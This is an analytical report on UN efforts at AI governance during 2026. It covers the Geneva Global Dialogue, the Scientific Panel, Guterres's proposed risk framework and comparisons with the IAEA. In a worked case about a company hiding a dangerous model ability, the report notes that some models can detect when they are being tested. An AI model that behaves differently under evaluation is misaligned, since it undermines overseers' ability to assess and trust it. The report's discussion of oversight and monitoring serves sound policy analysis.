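The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres told the meeting that 193 nations were taking part, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke in favour of AI adoption and economic growth.

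The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so investment is essential. The third is that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Almost any government could accept all four, and none commits a state to do anything by a given date.

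Tanner and colleagues report that in more than 1,500 written submissions to the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Since Member States control both bodies, the UN process may well do more to spread AI than to restrain it.

The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. This consultation is the closest the August 2025 resolution comes to a negotiation, and its result will only be an input to the review of the Compact.

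### Guterres's argument, from Bletchley to Geneva

Guterres spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, a week after launching the Advisory Body. According to UNRIC's *Secretary-General*, a UN account of the speech, he called for a "united, sustained, global strategy" and for frameworks to deal with the release of powerful models that criminals or terrorists might use. He also wanted every country to have access to AI and the infrastructure it needs. He still spoke of global oversight in general terms, without tying it to an institution.

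In a February 2025 speech in Paris, *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, Guterres urged governments to create the scientific panel "without delay" and said the Global Dialogue would give all countries a voice. When he launched the Dialogue in New York that September, he called the panel the world's "early-warning system and evidence engine". He thought independent assessments would put policymakers everywhere on a more equal footing, even where governments had no experts of their own.

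Guterres explained in New Delhi in February 2026 how evidence could lead to common rules. Countries that share an account of what AI systems can do may find it easier to agree on how to test them. "When we agree on how to test systems and measure risk, we create interoperability," he said in a speech quoted in The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026). A start-up in New Delhi could then sell abroad because other countries would recognise the same benchmarks. Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* reports his warning that without a common baseline "fragmentation wins", and that incompatible rules raise costs and weaken safety.

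This argument appeals to self-interest. Even a government that does not want to restrain its companies may well want them to pass one set of tests instead of many. The incentive is strongest for ordinary commercial products. A country racing to build the most powerful model gains little from interoperability if the tests would slow it down.

In New Delhi, Guterres also set a target of $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in poorer countries. He said this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN India, 2026). By July more than 20 states had nominated centres for a related training network, but he had not yet submitted his recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly. For many developing countries this help is the main reason to take part, much as help with nuclear technology drew states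 into the IAEA.

Guterres went furthest in his Geneva speech. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", and said systems with global reach must meet standards worthy of global trust. He also proposed a child safety pledge under which companies would accept independent oversight and test systems that children can use.

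Guterres did not name the IAEA in Paris, New York or Geneva, and the UN's accounts of his speeches at Bletchley and New Delhi do not mention it either. In Geneva, he listed nuclear energy with aviation and medicine as technologies that people trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". He was repeating the principle of outside accountability from June 2023, but without the institution. He gave no reason for the change. By then the Advisory Body had advised against an agency for the time being and Member States had chosen other bodies, so continuing to ask for one would have meant arguing against the mandate he was carrying out.

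### The incremental case and the charge of delay

The Advisory Body's basic argument for the incremental path, drawn from the IPCC's history, is that a shared scientific understanding is "necessary to trigger a commonly accepted policy response". Guterres told the panel's first meeting that its work would move decision-makers "from competing claims to shared facts", and from there to workable solutions, according to *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Spain's representative told the General Assembly that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called the August resolution a "timely and substantive step" at a time when consensus was elusive.

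American opposition strengthens this case, because a body that can begin work without the leading AI power may be worth more than a stronger one that cannot. The panel needed no treaty, so the United States could vote against it but not stop it. Without American consent, an agency's inspectors could not reach about three quarters of the computing power in the panel's estimate.

Critics answer that governments can spend years on reports and meetings while the technology moves on. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* describes a UN struggling with technologies that "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form". CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that after Geneva, a civil society group asked the co-chairs to include red lines in their summary, including bans on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that enhances chemical, biological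 or nuclear threats. The four areas of convergence include no bans. Participants in a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised were more positive about Geneva overall, but some found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear.

The IPCC is a mixed precedent for the scientific panel. Governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992, four years after the IPCC was created, yet global emissions kept rising for decades. Shared evidence helped governments negotiate, but it was not enough to make them accept the cost of cutting emissions.

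Defenders can reply that the panel did not displace binding rules, because none were on offer. Before the panel existed, the Advisory Body had found little demand for an agency. Guterres also did not treat the panel's work as a reason to delay. Presenting its report on 1 July 2026, he told governments, "Do not wait", and warned that the more AI advanced without shared rules, the less say they and their people would have, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

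The voting record partly supports this reply. The United States, whose consent matters most for binding rules, also opposes the panel, so it has not used the panel as an excuse for delay. The charge is more plausible for Russia, which rejected supranational oversight of AI in 2023 and voted for the panel in 2026. A government with that view gives up very little by supporting a body that can only publish reports.

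## How the adopted bodies compare with what he asked for, and his call of November 2026

In his July 2023 speech to the Security Council, Guterres described the new UN entity mainly by its tasks and left its legal form open. The table compares those tasks with what the UN has in December 2026. It also includes verification and enforcement, which he did not ask for in that speech but which people usually associate with an IAEA for AI.

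| Task | What Guterres asked for in July 2023 | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling expertise | Gather expertise and make it available to governments | The Scientific Panel's 40 experts, who publish a yearly report and shorter briefs |
| Assessing risk | Implied, since the IPCC was one of his models | The Scientific Panel, working from existing research |
| Setting standards | Implied by "internationally-agreed mechanisms" of governance | No common standards; the Global Dialogue can discuss them |
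| Monitoring | Yes, by name | None |
| Verification | Not mentioned | None |
| Enforcement | Not mentioned | None |
| Support for poorer countries | Help countries benefit from AI and close a "huge skills gap" | A network of training centres; a proposed fund |

The adopted bodies fall furthest short of what Guterres asked for on monitoring. No UN body regularly collects information from governments or companies about which frontier models they are training, what their safety tests found or what went wrong after release.

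Support for poorer countries has moved faster. By November 2026 the training network had 27 centres in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), although the fund was still a proposal. This support can also contribute to safety. On 22 November the Scientific Panel published a brief on the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that models perform far worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them.

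### A worked case: a company hides a dangerous ability

Suppose a company's own tests show that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The company tells no one and goes ahead with its plans to release the model.

An inspecting agency could act if the company's home state had signed a treaty that required developers to declare such results and let inspectors in. Inspectors could ask for the test records, question staff and run their own tests. If they found the ability, they would report it to the agency's board, which could call on the home government to stop the release and, if it refused, refer the matter to the Security Council. The IAEA's equivalent steps against Iran took nearly fifteen months, whereas a company can release a model in a day. If the home state were the United States or China, it could veto any action by the Council.

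The inspectors might find nothing, because monitoring a data centre can reveal a large training run but not what the finished model can do, and some models can now detect when someone is testing them. The agency's best source might be an employee who knew about the results, and the agency would at least give that person somewhere to report them.

The Scientific Panel has no right to ask the company anything. If outside researchers had published evidence of similar abilities in other models, the panel could warn governments that new models might have them too. If an employee leaked the test results, the panel could assess them and its co-chairs could brief the General Assembly, but they could not tell any government to block the release.

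The Global Dialogue could do less, because it meets for only two days a year and has no investigators. A government that already knew about the model could raise it at the next session, in May 2027, and the co-chairs might mention the concern in their summary.

Both UN bodies therefore depend on someone else to disclose the danger, and neither gives the company a strong reason to do so. Many governments could do little even if they were warned. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

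### September 2026: a race to the bottom

By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown in frontier AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX also said development needed to slow, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from the idea.

Guterres responded at a press conference on 16 September, the date given in AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). He warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety". According to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), he said the countries with the most advanced AI should make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guard rails. He also wanted a shared understanding of when more powerful systems might need stronger safeguards. The Advisory Body had suggested thresholds of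 this kind two years earlier.

A reporter asked whether the leaders coming to New York the following week should hold an AI summit. Guterres replied that there was no time to prepare one properly, but that a serious summit would make sense "at the right moment" if companies, scientists and civil society took part alongside governments.

He returned to the subject when he opened the General Assembly's annual debate on 22 September. Moyo (2026) reported in *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* that he said data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determined the balance of power, as territory, industry and finance had done before. He saw the main threat in the lack of accountability and oversight, more than in the technology itself. Gill later counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017, though they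 may disagree about what to do.

### The Bridgetown summit and the proposed framework

On 23 November 2026, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders and heads of national AI safety institutes. They left military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate an agreement.

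Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would have six parts, as allAfrica lists them:

- safety measures that all countries share
- testing methods that countries have in common
- clearly defined standards and safeguards
- minimum rules on transparency
- independent oversight of the most advanced models, including outside evaluation
- help for every country to apply the other five

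He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries already share lessons from aviation accidents in a similar way. Such openness would help with the hidden ability in the worked case only if it covered what companies discover in their own tests, before anyone is harmed.

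Guterres asked governments both to start talks on a framework and to finish it within a year, though news reports differ on which request they describe. allAfrica, which carries the UN's own news report, quotes him calling on Member States to "begin discussions". The AFP report in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him asking them "to develop within the next year" a framework with independent and credible oversight. Governments would therefore start talking now and have a framework by about November 2027, during the General Assembly session that is due to review the Global Digital Compact.

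The Euronews headline *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) slightly overstates what Guterres asked for. Governments could agree on a framework by the deadline and still need years to put its safeguards into practice.

"Independent oversight" does not imply a new agency. Three days before the summit, Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own national safety institutions. The overseer could therefore be a national institute or a private auditor, and Guterres did not say which he preferred. A national institute could be independent of the company it examines but still answer to that company's home government, whereas an IAEA inspector is independent of both.

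Guterres did not rule out an agency either. In Bridgetown he said that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped for a shift of power from states to a few companies. He called for deep reform of global governance and argued that the UN had the legitimacy to lead it. The framework would revive much of what he had asked for in 2023, including common standards and some sharing of information by developers, and governments would not have to create a new institution first.

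Other leaders at the summit suggested ways to put pressure on companies that would not require an inspectorate. Mottley wanted governments to have a "kill switch" that would cut off a frontier laboratory's models in an emergency, and thought buyers should make this a condition of sale. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

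Both proposals resemble the way countries turn away aircraft that fall short of ICAO's standards. They would work best for large markets, because losing the European Union as a customer would hurt a frontier developer much more than losing Barbados. They would do little about a model that a company keeps for its own use.

The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite its title, its main request, according to Xinhua, was for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants separately urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Norway and Finland had already issued a call to control such models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November.

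### The Security Council on 24 November, and the weapons treaty

Guterres spoke to the Security Council the next day, in a debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. As he had in Geneva in July, he asked governments to use the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also asked them to work towards the risk framework, but its account of this speech gives no deadline.

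To "verify risks" here means to test what a model can do. IAEA inspectors go further and check whether a government is keeping a promise. Guterres has moved closer to the IAEA's methods since 2023, but governments still have not made the promises that inspectors would check.

He also told the Council that AI was making falsehoods spread faster, that commercial and geopolitical rivalry had set off an uncontrolled race, and that AI was shaping decisions about whom to kill in war. He said that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He repeated his call for governments to urgently start negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control.

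Guterres had been far more specific about autonomous weapons than about AI in general. In July 2023 he asked states to conclude, by 2026, a legally binding treaty banning those that operate without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war. The treaty would regulate all other autonomous weapons. He specified no prohibition, legal form or deadline for the AI entity he proposed.

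States will almost certainly miss that deadline, since five weeks before the end of 2026 Guterres was still asking them to begin negotiations. Government experts have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They work by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

The risk framework now has a one-year deadline too, which may be easier to meet because the framework would not bind anyone and does not cover weapons. But as the treaty's history shows, a Secretary-General can set a deadline without having any means of making governments meet it.

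### Do weak bodies grow into strong ones?

The case for starting small depends partly on what the two UN bodies lead to. Gill called them "building blocks of a new architecture of technology governance" when they were launching in September 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*. Climate policy and nuclear inspection are the two obvious precedents for building on a start like this.

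The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and that December the General Assembly launched negotiations on a climate treaty. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, signed in 1992, required governments to report their emissions but set no binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, reports its progress for outside experts to review, and faces no penalty if it misses the target.

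Climate policy therefore went from shared evidence to regular monitoring, which is the task most clearly missing for AI. This required a separate treaty, and the IPCC itself never gained any power over states. The precedent is weaker for enforcement, since countries could withdraw when the obligations became burdensome. The convention came four years after the IPCC's founding, which was fast for diplomacy, but AI systems can improve a great deal within months.

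The IAEA did gain power over time. It began by inspecting mainly what it had helped to supply, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later gave it a much larger job. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under ordinary safeguards. This failure led to the Additional Protocol.

This history helps the case for founding an agency early, but it is a poor guide to what the Scientific Panel might become. The IAEA's founding treaty provided for inspectors, and later agreements extended that power, whereas the panel has no power to inspect.

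The Non-Proliferation Treaty also suited the strongest countries. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty let them keep their own weapons and did not oblige them to accept inspectors. For AI, the most important inspections would be in the countries that already lead the field. The United States and China would have to accept limits on their own developers, and there is little Cold War precedent for leading powers accepting such limits through an international agency.

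In both cases, new powers came from agreements that governments negotiated separately, sometimes after an alarming failure. Governments that start with a panel can still negotiate such an agreement later, and starting with an agency would not guarantee that they do. An existing agency would have one advantage after a serious AI accident, because it would already have trained staff and a legal basis for inspections, and governments could expand its work instead of creating a new body.

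### Would the United States and China consent?

The American government has accepted a voluntary approach at home. In September 2026 President Donald Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and said efforts to limit the technology were part of a conspiracy, the Jamaica Gleaner reported. Later that month he hosted American technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). A voluntary code does not give other countries a way to check whether companies follow it.

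The United States opposed the Scientific Panel but has not boycotted the UN's meetings. It sent an official to Geneva, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown. The United States may be willing to discuss safety in a forum even if it would reject that forum's authority over American companies.

China has been friendlier to the UN. It voted for the panel and nominated a centre for the training network. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in the city. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share technology with developing countries and coordinate rules and technical standards. They also said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

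Guterres spoke at the same conference, which President Xi Jinping also attended, on 17 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting ended. He said that a few countries or companies should not govern AI alone and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He set three priorities: more capacity in developing countries, international safety standards and a smaller environmental footprint. He said governments should adopt common approaches to testing and risk management, grounded in international law. He wanted the large AI companies to disclose their environmental impact and run their systems on renewable energy by 2030.

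Much of this matched China's message about sharing technology and avoiding exclusive clubs. The request for common testing was harder for China to accept, because the tests would also apply to Chinese developers. Supporting the UN requires little of China as long as no UN body can examine an unreleased Chinese model.

In September Guterres put more weight on an understanding among the countries with the most advanced AI. This does not necessarily contradict his Shanghai speech, because a few governments could agree on guard rails first and the rest could help turn them into common standards. But smaller countries would then be discussing rules that others had largely written. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

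AFP, reporting from Bridgetown, judged international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That judgement is persuasive for an inspectorate, which could do little in either country without its government's permission. The risk framework could begin without the two countries. Other governments could agree on tests, share incident reports and require evidence of safety from companies that want to sell to them. But they could not make an American or Chinese developer open an unreleased model to outsiders, so the hidden ability in the worked case could still go undetected.

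Most of the year that Guterres gave governments will fall in his successor's term. The Security Council had not chosen a successor by early December 2026, so this report cannot give the next Secretary-General's position on AI. According to The Express Tribune, Guterres said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".
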